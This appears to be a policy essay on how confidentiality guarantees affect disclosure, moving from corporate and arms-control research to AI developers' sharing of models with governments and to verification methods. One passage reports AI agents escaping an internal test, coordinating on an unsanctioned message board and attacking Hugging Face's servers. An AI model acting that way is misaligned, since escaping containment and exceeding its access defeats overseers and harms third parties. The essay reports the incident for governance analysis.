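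American securities rules require companies to file their important contracts but let them redact certain passages. Until 2019, a company normally had to send the SEC the full text and ask permission to redact, so officials saw everything while the public saw a redacted copy. *Redacted Disclosure* (Verrecchia and Weber, 2006) compared companies that redacted contracts with others that did not. Companies in more competitive industries were more likely to redact. Redaction also seemed to reduce trading in a company's shares and widen the gap between buying and selling prices, as one would expect if investors feared that others knew more than they did.

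In *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (2016), Boone, Floros and Johnson found that nearly 40 per cent of the companies they studied had redacted something in their filings when first selling shares to the public. These companies sold their shares at a steeper discount to the price the market soon set than the others did. If companies accept a worse price to keep a supplier's terms private, their fear of competitors is probably real. But companies that redact also differ from those that don't in other ways, such as how much research they do, and this might also explain the discount.

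*Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure* (Li, Lin and Zhang, 2018) deals with that problem better. It uses a legal doctrine that lets an employer stop a former employee from joining a competitor if the new job would inevitably lead them to use the old employer's secrets. Some American state courts adopted the doctrine at different times, so the study could compare companies in states that had just adopted it with companies elsewhere over the same years. Companies in the adopting states became less willing to name their customers in annual reports.

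Stronger legal protection led to less disclosure in this study, probably because a secret is more valuable to its owner when departing staff can't take it with them, so the owner loses more by publishing it. A similar thing could happen with AI. A developer that has spent heavily on guarding its training methods has more to lose from giving a copy to an authority with ordinary security than a careless developer whose methods are already circulating. However, the study covers disclosure to the public and does not show that companies tell regulators less when secrecy law is stronger.

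The closest test of a confidentiality guarantee comes from a 2012 US law meant to encourage smaller companies to go public. It let companies with less than $1 billion in annual revenue submit draft registration documents to the SEC confidentially. Previously, a company that filed and then called off the sale had already shown competitors its accounts. In *The JOBS Act and IPO Volume* (2015), Dambra, Field and Gustafson estimated that the law led to 21 more initial public offerings a year, an increase of 25 per cent, after allowing for market conditions. The increase was largest among biotechnology and drug companies, which have a lot of sensitive information to protect.

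The same law also reduced the number of years of audited accounts that these companies had to provide, and biotechnology shares were rising strongly at the time, so the result can't be attributed to confidentiality alone. The secrecy was also temporary, because a company that went ahead had to publish its documents before the sale. Still, the study suggests that a private channel can bring in companies that would otherwise stay away. It provides less evidence about how candid those companies were with the SEC. Measuring that would require comparing what the SEC received with what companies knew, which none of these studies could do.

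### Confidential reports from pilots and controllers

Aviation provides better evidence on C, the cost of what a report reveals about the person who files it. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report dangerous mistakes. They were wary because the FAA could also suspend their licences. The following year the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports.

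NASA staff remove names and other identifying details from each report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System before anyone else sees it. The FAA has promised not to use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of crimes or accidents. It also waives the fine or suspension for many unintentional violations if the pilot reported within ten days. NASA received roughly 100,000 reports a year before the pandemic, and has received around two million in all. Nobody knows how many mistakes went unreported, and NASA warns that voluntary reports can't show how often a problem occurs.

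In 2001, Denmark's parliament changed the law so that air traffic controllers had to report safety incidents, received immunity if they did so promptly and faced a fine if they didn't. Officials who revealed the identity of a controller who had filed a report could also be fined, and journalists could no longer obtain the reports under freedom-of-information law. The air traffic company received 980 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before (Nørbjerg, 2003, *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*).

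Some of that jump may be because the new system counted a much broader range of incidents than the old one. Even a much smaller increase would be impressive, but Denmark introduced confidentiality, immunity and a penalty for not reporting at the same time, so the figures can't show whether confidentiality alone would have been enough.

Surveillance seems to have helped too. In the 1980s the FAA introduced software that automatically detected when aircraft under its control flew too close together. Tamuz's *The Impact of Computer Surveillance on Air Safety Reporting* (1987) found that reports of such incidents to NASA's system then rose. A pilot who expected the computer to catch a mistake had a stronger reason to report it first and claim the immunity. In the formula, q had gone up, and the secrecy rules had stayed the same.

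This evidence supports confidential channels for AI incident reports, where companies fear fines and lawsuits. It has little bearing on the disclosure of weights or training methods, because a pilot's account of a missed altitude has no commercial value. NASA can also hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but no authority could do the same for one of the few frontier developers.

### Why rival states rarely let each other look

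A government that opens its sites to a rival has to worry about war as well as competition. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) examine why more states don't agree to limit their arms and let inspectors in. An arms race costs both sides money, and they could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to limits. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but inspections can make cheating visible.

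In their model, state B can secretly invest in weapons, and state A can respond with an attack or an arms build-up of its own. An investment costs B an amount k and succeeds in any one round with probability λ. If it fails, monitoring detects it with probability τ. A deal saves the two sides the cost of arming and fighting, a saving of S that A can offer B as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, B will keep the deal if:

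[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than under punishment. The bracket is the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because the weapons appear or because monitors spot the attempt. The formula resembles the company's calculation, with the lost reward in place of the fine.

With invented values of 10 per cent for λ, 10 for S, 50 for G (the weapons' value to B) and 1 for k, monitoring must detect at least a third of failed attempts. If G were 80, it would have to detect at least two-thirds. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

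The model also includes a security requirement, which limits how much monitoring B can accept. Inspectors who look for banned weapons may also learn where a base is weak or how few shells a country has. Beyond a certain level of openness, A would do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal, and B, knowing this, won't open up that far. If the most B can safely accept is monitoring that detects half of failed attempts, a deal is possible in the first example but not in the second. In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, the two sides could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

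Coe and Vaynman tested the model on Iraq after 1990, the great powers between the world wars and the Cold War superpowers. In Iraq, the same security office hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have helped anyone who wanted to overthrow him. Between the wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in plain view, but not aircraft, because a civilian factory could switch to making bombers. Britain opposed the inspections that might have solved this problem. A minister feared they would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning how small British stocks were.

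The best illustration is the 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but dropped the idea when its own officials concluded that they could not accept such inspections at home. Both sides accepted a later proposal that gave inspectors access to only one production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

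Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of military spending over the past two centuries. This shows how much was at stake in the cases, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Other explanations also fit. The successful talks on intermediate-range missiles began in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and a new leader may have mattered as much as a better sensor. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). The American rejection of the biological weapons protocol in 2001 also doesn't fit the trade-off neatly, because officials doubted that any inspection could work.

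Applying the model to an AI treaty means asking which other secrets inspectors could learn while checking what they need to see. Large data centres resemble battleships because they are big, few and slow to build, so rivals may be able to count them from a distance. The computing inside them is much more like the aircraft factory, because the same chips can train a customer-service model one week and a military one the next.

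In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain that inspectors have to look harder when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and that looking harder exposes more confidential information when a technology is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Both conditions apply to AI. However, private companies own most of the large AI sites, and Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less dangerous at civilian sites than at military ones.

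### Giving secrets to a trusted third party

One way around the trade-off is an outside monitor that shares only its conclusions, as the IAEA mostly does. Coe and Vaynman accept this in principle but point out that both sides must believe the monitor will report a violation and that their rival's spies won't infiltrate it.

In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson study whether such monitors draw out information. They begin with a "disclosure dilemma." A state or company may have information that would prove a violation or clear its own name, but publishing it would let others adapt in harmful ways. For example, after Germany released drone photographs of the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders learned enough from them to return to mass graves and destroy evidence. Redacting the sensitive parts often doesn't work, because states and companies have reasons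 to lie and others need not believe a claim without the proof.

An international body that can keep secrets can examine the evidence itself and publish only its conclusion. After the war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia adopted stronger rules for protecting confidential evidence, the United States supplied intelligence that helped the tribunal indict leaders including Slobodan Milošević. In Carnegie and Carson's sample of 106 international organisations, almost half had some process for handling sensitive information.

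Carnegie and Carson tested the idea statistically in two areas. *Nuclear Proliferation* (Carnegie and Carson 2020) combines new data on intelligence that states gave the IAEA with all known cases of states seeking nuclear weapons. After the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The files behind an earlier article, *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019), draw on papers released by the CIA and on the IAEA's own documents.

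The trade study, *International Trade* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020), deals more closely with company secrets. It compares what governments gave the World Trade Organization (WTO), which handles trade disputes between governments, before and after the WTO strengthened its protection for commercial information. Governments provided more information after the reforms, and trade cooperation improved in the industries where that information mattered. Before the reforms, when Brazil accused Canada in 1998 of unfairly subsidising its aircraft industry, Canada held back much of the information that might have cleared it, which made it look guiltier.

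These are the most relevant statistics for this subject, and the results support each other despite coming from two very different fields. The nuclear result is more open to other explanations, because the IAEA tightened its secrecy in the 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme and the end of the Cold War. Both events gave the United States reasons to share more and to press suspects harder, regardless of how the IAEA handled its files. The measure also misses secret sharing whose records haven't been released, which better statistics can't fix, and the CIA has released far more records than most intelligence services.

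A vault of confidential evidence also gives power to the governments that supply it, because they can hand over evidence against their rivals and withhold evidence about their friends. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers intelligence sharing critical to verification but risky for both the intelligence agencies and the inspecting body. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American think tank, described one such risk. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA claimed that Western countries wanted "intelligence-driven safeguards" to pry into the national security of developing countries.

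How well these results apply to AI depends on whether the information is about the party disclosing it or someone else. A state with intelligence about another state's hidden nuclear plant usually wants the IAEA to know. Much the same would apply to a report on someone else's undeclared data centre, and a treaty body with strong confidentiality protections might well receive more such reports. A developer's own test results may clear it, as Canada's papers might have done. If they would incriminate it, Carnegie and Carson's theory gives it no reason to disclose them, even with stronger protections.

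### Few companies, enormous secrets

These findings are hard to apply to AI developers, partly because the studies of share offerings and contracts cover hundreds or thousands of companies, whereas only a handful build the most advanced models. Suppose an authority offers five developers a new guarantee that has no effect, and each is as likely to report more next year as less. By chance, all five will report more about 3 per cent of the time, and at least four will about 19 per cent of the time. In practice, developers also copy each other and their models change every few months, so the authority could learn even less from comparing the two years.

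The difference in stakes is a bigger obstacle. Companies that redact contracts are mostly protecting prices, customers and terms of supply. Losing these rarely threatens the business, and nobody can use them to attack infrastructure. Even if guarantees made companies more open about customer names, the company's formula would still predict that they would withhold model weights until the risk of a leak was close to zero. The effects in these studies are therefore a better guide to compute data and incident reports than to weights, because compute data and incident reports are closer in value to the secrets studied.

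No public dataset of AI filings exists either. The EU could not compel answers from model providers until August 2026, and California keeps its risk reports secret. This makes it harder for researchers to test whether confidentiality works. Authorities could publish useful counts without exposing anyone, such as how often they had to repeat a request and how many answers changed when they did.

No published survey appears to have asked developers which files they would withhold from an authority, or what assurances would change their minds. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey sent to 92 people at AI companies, universities and campaign groups. Of the 51 who replied, 98 per cent at least somewhat agreed that leading developers should test for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit their models. The questions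 were about what developers should do, and people who support audits in a questionnaire may still object when an auditor asks for the weights. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts for their study of verification, mainly to work out which technical methods were feasible.

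## What frontier AI developers have shared with governments so far

Announcements, leaks and one lawsuit have revealed a good deal about what AI developers share with governments, mostly under voluntary arrangements, and show fairly clearly what companies will let officials do with a model. The companies' reasons for agreeing are harder to establish, because the US government invites them to cooperate but has also shown that it can cut off their products.

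### Early tests by the American and British institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company. The British institute also depends on companies cooperating voluntarily.

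The testers get more access than paying customers do. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given the two institutes several versions of its systems, from ones with no safeguards to fully protected ones. It also gave them internal documents and live scores from its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. OpenAI gave the British institute non-public information about its safeguards. This level of access is closest to what Charnock and colleagues call grey-box access.

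The companies got free expert help in return. American testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker could have combined the flaws to take control of the agent. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. A developer might well accept some risk of a leak to get this kind of help.

No public account describes either institute taking a copy of a model's weights. However, the US government does run OpenAI models on its own machines. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, for government scientists to use. This requires the model's weights to be on the laboratory's computer. OpenAI made the deal as a supplier, with a site that has guarded nuclear secrets since the 1940s, so it is weak evidence of what a company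 would give a regulator. It does show that developers have no absolute rule against sharing weights, and that their decision depends on who receives the weights and what they get in return.

The UK and US AI Safety Institutes have published some of their results. In May 2024 the UK institute reported on five models, identified only by colour. In November and December the two institutes published joint reports on named models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The reports gave scores on cyber, biology and software tasks, but little information that would help a rival build a better model.

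The American institute may since have stopped publishing reports on its model assessments. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) mentions reports that, days after the June 2026 executive order, the administration told it to stop. By then, companies had been sharing models for nearly two years with institutes that published some findings. Those publications evidently had not driven the companies away, although the institutes chose what to publish and the companies could have left at any time.

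### Thirty days under the June 2026 order

Executive Order 14409 shifted American testing from a standards body towards the security agencies. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process that measures their cyber abilities. The government's window of up to 30 days ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, which may be well before the public gets it. The government also helps choose those partners.

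The order's conditions on this access cover intellectual property, confidentiality and insider risk. *New AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, calls these protections critical for developers who want to stop their models from spreading further, including through public records requests. But the order's closing provisions state that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States. If an official leaked a model, its developer could not sue for breach of the order and would have to rely on a separate agreement with the government or on general trade-secret law.

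The order also rules out any mandatory licence for new models. The Congressional Research Service warned that major developers could stay out of the arrangement, and that those taking part might face more probing questions about architecture, training data and safety testing. It also warned that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract hackers.

Officials met the 1 August deadline for completing the framework that fills in these terms. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House declined to publish the framework. An official conceded that it was unclassified but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

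According to sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. Only a limited number of government employees could use a model during the review. The government would store models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them.

If that account is right, American developers have been promised two of the better safeguards from the chemical weapons treaty, limited access and a record of that access. The word "store" is more worrying, because storing a model normally means holding its weights. If it means that here, the framework would go further than anything the two institutes are known to have done. The sources may have used the word loosely, to describe secure rooms where staff log in to the developer's servers. The public can't check which they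 meant, though this matters more than any other term in the framework.

At a meeting on 4 August, officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release. This reduces the harm a leak could do, because little about a model due out in three weeks will stay secret, except for its weights and the version without safeguards. It also gives the government less time to act on what it finds.

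Most of the industry was not at that meeting. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the companies that attended agreed to the arrangement, while much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Any confidentiality guarantees in the framework can't have made smaller developers more willing to share their data, because those developers haven't read them.

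### Gold Eagle and a law that kept expiring

The order also created a clearinghouse where AI developers and infrastructure operators can share information about software flaws. The White House launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, without identifying the participants or the terms. Companies there mostly share flaws that AI models have found in other parties' software, rather than their own secrets. Reporting these flaws can expose a company to a lawsuit from the software's maker or to accusations of colluding with competitors.

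The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes most of those risks for companies that follow its procedures. They can't be sued for sharing information about cyber threats, which the law defines broadly enough to include security flaws, and they don't break antitrust law by exchanging such information for security purposes. What they send the government keeps its trade-secret protection and is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Officials generally may not use it to regulate the sender's lawful activities, a limit that the executive order refers to only vaguely. The act provides the most complete confidentiality guarantee that an American AI company can currently rely on. A president cannot grant the same protection by order, because only Congress can bar a lawsuit.

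The law's protections are temporary, however. They lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress has extended them twice since, most recently to 30 September 2026. At Gold Eagle's launch, a senior official said that without another extension "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which quotes the remark, points out that the law shields those who share information but does not authorise the clearinghouse.

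In August the Senate and the House passed rival bills to keep the government funded. The Senate's bill extended the 2015 protections to 11 December, and the House's did not extend them. The government cited the 2015 law on 30 October to withhold documents, but this does not show that Congress renewed it, because those documents all date from before 30 September. Information that companies share before the law expires stays protected afterwards, so a lapse would affect only new reports.

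The six-week lapse in legal protections in 2025 is a better natural experiment than most of those described so far, because the agencies and their computers stayed the same. A count of the threat reports companies sent before, during and after the lapse would be very useful, though companies that expected Congress to restore the protections retroactively may have had little reason to change what they did.

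### Sixty pages, all withheld

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four federal agencies for the framework and related papers. It wanted the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the scheme, and said it was not seeking the classified tests. One agency replied that it lacked the staff to answer quickly, two did not respond in time to the request for fast treatment, and one asked the group to resubmit its request by another route. The group sued on 1 September.

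In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records. The government then declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government's letter of 30 October came with a list of the records it had found and its reason for withholding each one. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an account of that list on the news blog Bot Mutiny, counts 30 records totaling 60 pages, none of which the government would release even in part.

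| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (the 2015 law), 5 (internal advice) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

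The claim for the 28 messages is the most familiar. The government argues that the names of the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists the companies submitted. Companies usually keep such lists private, which is most of what the Supreme Court has required since 2019. The weak point is that the government helped choose the partners, so the final names partly reflect its own decisions, and Exemption 4 does not cover information the government generates.

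The case for withholding the framework looks weaker. Exemption 1 covers only properly classified documents, and in August an official had described the framework as unclassified. Agencies may classify a document after someone requests it, but only under stricter procedures, so a judge could reasonably want to know who classified this one and when. Exemption 5 protects the government's internal discussions, but officials had gone through the framework with companies, and in 2001 the Supreme Court refused to extend the exemption to papers exchanged with outsiders pursuing their own interests. The 2015 law protects threat information that companies send to the government, so it seems unlikely to cover seven pages of rules that the government wrote and showed to companies.

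The government did not claim Exemption 4 for the framework, meaning it did not argue that publishing the rules would reveal any company's secrets. It could publish the rules that protect developers' data without disclosing the data itself. The rules of every confidentiality regime described earlier are public, including the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex and Article 78 of the EU AI Act.

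The government offered only one record on its legal authority, the draft order from May, and listed none that set out the terms for Gold Eagle. Companies may have joined without written terms, or the search may have missed them. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the claims. Protect Democracy can contest the claims, and the judge may read the documents in private before deciding.

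### Keeping models from British testers

It is still unclear whether the framework limits what companies may share with other governments. In August, Axios's sources did not know whether a foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed sharing models with foreign governments among the matters that the unpublished text leaves unsettled.

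Politico reported that in September the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that later withheld the 60 pages, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American officials had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official explained that the models came from American companies and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The request fits the wording of the order, which gives the US government its 30 days before "other" partners get theirs, but it may have been a separate instruction.

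Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British and announced that only certain American organisations could use it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Either the policy was less uniform than the official suggested, or the Americans had finished reviewing Astra first.

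The official gave a security reason for the request, saying the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were safe from a new model before partners received it. Nobody suggested that the British institute had leaked anything or that its secrecy rules were poor. If security was the real motive, stronger British guarantees would have made no difference.

Diplomacy did make a difference. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again test models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes the reversal as a win for the British prime minister. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to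 be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Among the cases in which states have limited the sharing of company data, this one most resembles Iran's, but only in that access stopped and politicians negotiated over its return, with no new secrecy measure at issue. The countries are otherwise very different. Britain and the United States are close allies that have shared intelligence for decades, which suggests that an institute in a less friendly country should expect even less access.

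### What invited evaluators may publish

Companies also give access to outsiders who do not work for a government, and what those outsiders may publish helps show how much secrecy the companies need. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident. It had also invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate, and they published their own analysis the same day. They drew on about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' actions and described how roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and some 700 had joined the attack.

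In its complaint, Protect Democracy contrasts this prompt disclosure with the government's silence and argues that safety research depends on such disclosure. The contrast is fair, though limited. The public had two detailed accounts within about six weeks of an embarrassing failure, and neither required OpenAI to give up its weights or training methods. A record of what agents did during an attack is more like an incident report than a trade secret.

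OpenAI chose its investigators, and a company that does so can also set their terms. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. METR added that this was not true of its other published reports. It saw more than usual, but OpenAI had the final say over what it could publish.

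That trade becomes harder as evaluators get more access. An evaluator who works inside a company for months, with roughly the access of an employee, will see training methods, product plans and perhaps evidence of carelessness, often in the same document. The company has a legitimate interest in removing the methods and plans from a public report, but it also has an interest in removing the evidence of carelessness. Readers can't tell which of these a redacted passage contained.

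California's SB 53 partly addresses this for documents that developers publish themselves, by requiring them to describe what kind of information they removed and why. Evaluators could put the same rule in their contracts. They could also let the company remove only trade secrets and dangerous details, and send disputes over any passage to an independent person who can read the original. The second idea resembles Gauci's proposal for disputes between companies and regulators. Companies might resist it, presumably because it would make their review much less useful for protecting their reputations.

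### Did secrecy buy the access?

Defenders of these arrangements can argue that they depend on secrecy. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institutes unprotected models and internal documents under agreements that did not require the results to be public. The companies that met White House officials in August accepted a framework based on nondisclosure. METR saw more of GPT-5 because OpenAI could approve what it wrote. If officials had insisted on publishing everything, companies would probably have withdrawn some of this access, since no law required them to grant it. An American court protected the nuclear industry's voluntary safety reports for the same reason in 1992, which is a respectable precedent.

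Critics reply that much of the secrecy protects someone other than the developers. De Mooy accepts that governments should review powerful models before release and that some technical detail should stay classified. She notes that American export controls have for decades combined published thresholds, such as encryption key length, with classified assessment methods. The government could likewise publish which kinds of ability trigger a review, how long a review can last and how many models have been reviewed. About 100 organisations now have early access to models that their competitors can't use, and outsiders don't know how they were chosen. Publishing the selection criteria or the information about reviews would not reveal any developer's trade secrets.

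The critics' case is stronger on the framework, and the defenders' is stronger on test access. The American institute's agreements, the reports it published in 2024 and the companies' continued cooperation show that an authority can keep a developer's data secret and still give the public useful information. The Trump administration has not explained why it needs to tell the public less.

The events of June 2026 cast doubt on the assumption, which both sides tend to make, that companies cooperate because of the terms on offer. Ten days after the order invited developers to cooperate voluntarily, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models within 90 minutes. The directive relied on an export-control power that, according to Protect Democracy, the government had never used to control access to an AI model. The controls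 had ended by 30 June. Protect Democracy also alleges that OpenAI privately agreed late that month to limit its newest models to partners that the government had vetted.

De Mooy thinks the companies probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". In the formula from the previous section, the penalty for withholding a model had become the loss of every customer in the world for as long as the government liked. A company facing that would accept quite poor confidentiality terms. The September request about the British institute similarly left companies to choose between complying and risking the White House's displeasure, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek report based on Politico's.

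Pressure only partly explains why developers cooperate. Anthropic and OpenAI signed their agreements in 2024, long before the Commerce Department's directive, and the free security testing alone gave them a reason to sign. A developer can still cooperate grudgingly, by submitting a model late and answering questions briefly. Good protection might lead it to cooperate more fully, but nobody outside the government can currently observe whether it does.

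## Checking AI developers without copying their secrets

Chemical inspectors read some of a factory's most sensitive papers at the plant and leave them there. Engineers have proposed several ways to check AI developers without copying their secrets, from sending inspectors to a developer's offices to using mathematical proofs that reveal only whether a claim is true. In the cost model of a company's decision to disclose, a developer would risk its model weights only if the chance of a leak were close to zero. These methods reduce that chance. They vary in price, in maturity and in whom each side has to trust.

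### Inspectors and secure rooms

The simplest check is to inspect data centres in person. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an AI agreement. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start these inspections immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and install security cameras to make sure that none left the building. They would learn how much computing power the site has but nothing about the models on it. The developer would have to trust the inspectors to keep what they saw of the building confidential, and the inspectors could not tell from one visit whether there was another data centre elsewhere.

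Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away:

10 milliseconds × 300 kilometres ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres

Servers in several countries can narrow a chip's location to a region without revealing its exact address to the authority. But each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can answer in the chip's place from anywhere.

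Counting chips does not show what a model can do. To find out, an evaluator can test the model in a secure room at the developer's offices, on a computer with no outside connection, and leave with notes the developer has checked. The evaluator learns the test results and whatever appears on the screen, while the files stay in the building. The developer has to trust the evaluator to keep that information confidential, and the evaluator has to trust that the computer is running the real model. If the evaluator brings a computer instead, the developer has to load its model onto a machine it does not control.

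As a compromise between states that do not trust each other, Baker and colleagues suggest building a small computer cluster that both sides can guard and inspect. Large files could go in, but only a small amount of information, such as a verdict on compliance, could come out. A one-terabyte model contains eight trillion bits, while a pass-or-fail result is one bit, so a thousand tests would release at most 1,000 bits. Even a spy who wrote all the tests would need eight billion rounds of a thousand tests to extract the weights.

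Limiting how much information can leave an inspection protects model weights much better than it protects ideas. The answer to one well-chosen question could confirm a rival's guess that a developer uses a particular training method. Letting the developer read the questions first would help, but it would also reveal the test, which the EU's rule on switching off logs is meant to prevent.

### Hardware that neither side can read

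Hardware can do part of the work of guarding data. Some processors have a feature called Confidential Computing, which shields data in a trusted execution environment while a program works on it, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it.

To test a model this way, the developer and the authority first agree on a program and read its code. The developer encrypts its model, and the authority encrypts its questions, so that only the agreed program, running on a specific chip, can decrypt them. The chip runs the tests and releases the results, digitally signed to show that the agreed program produced them. The authority learns the results without seeing the model, and the developer can't tailor the model to questions it hasn't seen.

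Confidential Computing requires both sides to trust the chip's manufacturer. It relies on secure boot, which stops a chip from starting with unapproved system software, and the manufacturer normally decides what to approve. Nvidia and Huawei have both built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, but the US and China have little reason to trust each other's chips. Baker and colleagues think the manufacturer might be able to let a verifier chosen by both sides approve the software instead. The manufacturer could still hide a flaw in the chip itself, and Baker and colleagues list comparing a scan of a finished chip with its published design as an unsolved problem.

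Early trials suggest that the basic idea works. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted the technology by running confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. In 2025 Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype called *Attestable Audits*, which ran standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 model inside protected hardware. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chip, engineers at Phala Network, which sells confidential computing, found that the protection slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7 per cent and larger models hardly at all.

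Security is a harder problem than speed. In autumn 2025 several university teams published physical attacks on the protected modes of widely used server processors. They placed a cheap device between the processor and its memory. One team, which spent less than $1,000, could also fake the evidence used to show that Nvidia's protected chips are running as they should. The processor makers replied that they had not designed these modes to resist someone with physical access to the machine.

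That limit is reasonable for a bank that rents computers in a guarded data centre. In an inspection, however, whoever hosts the machine may have a reason to cheat. A developer could forge a pass, and an authority could try to extract the weights. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could defeat current versions of protected hardware. They would want chips that at least show signs of tampering, and random inspections to check for them. Protected hardware therefore reduces how much people see, but it still needs guarding.

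### Fingerprints filed in advance

An authority also needs to know that the model it tests is the one the developer trained or sells. A hash function can help by turning a file of any size into a short string, typically 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string.

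A developer could file a hash of its model's weights with the authority when training ends. Months later, an inspector on the developer's premises could hash the weights on the server and compare the two hashes. If they match, the weights have not changed. The authority holds only the 32-byte hash, and a thief could not reconstruct the weights from it.

A rival who obtains the hash of a short or predictable record can work out what the record says. If a developer files the hash of a form that states only how many chips a training run used, the rival could fill in the form with every number from one to a million, hash each version and look for the match. An ordinary laptop could do this in a few seconds. Developers can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it and keeping that number secret.

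Hashes can also protect a log. If each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, nobody can alter an old entry without changing every later hash. The authority then needs to keep only the latest hash to detect such a change.

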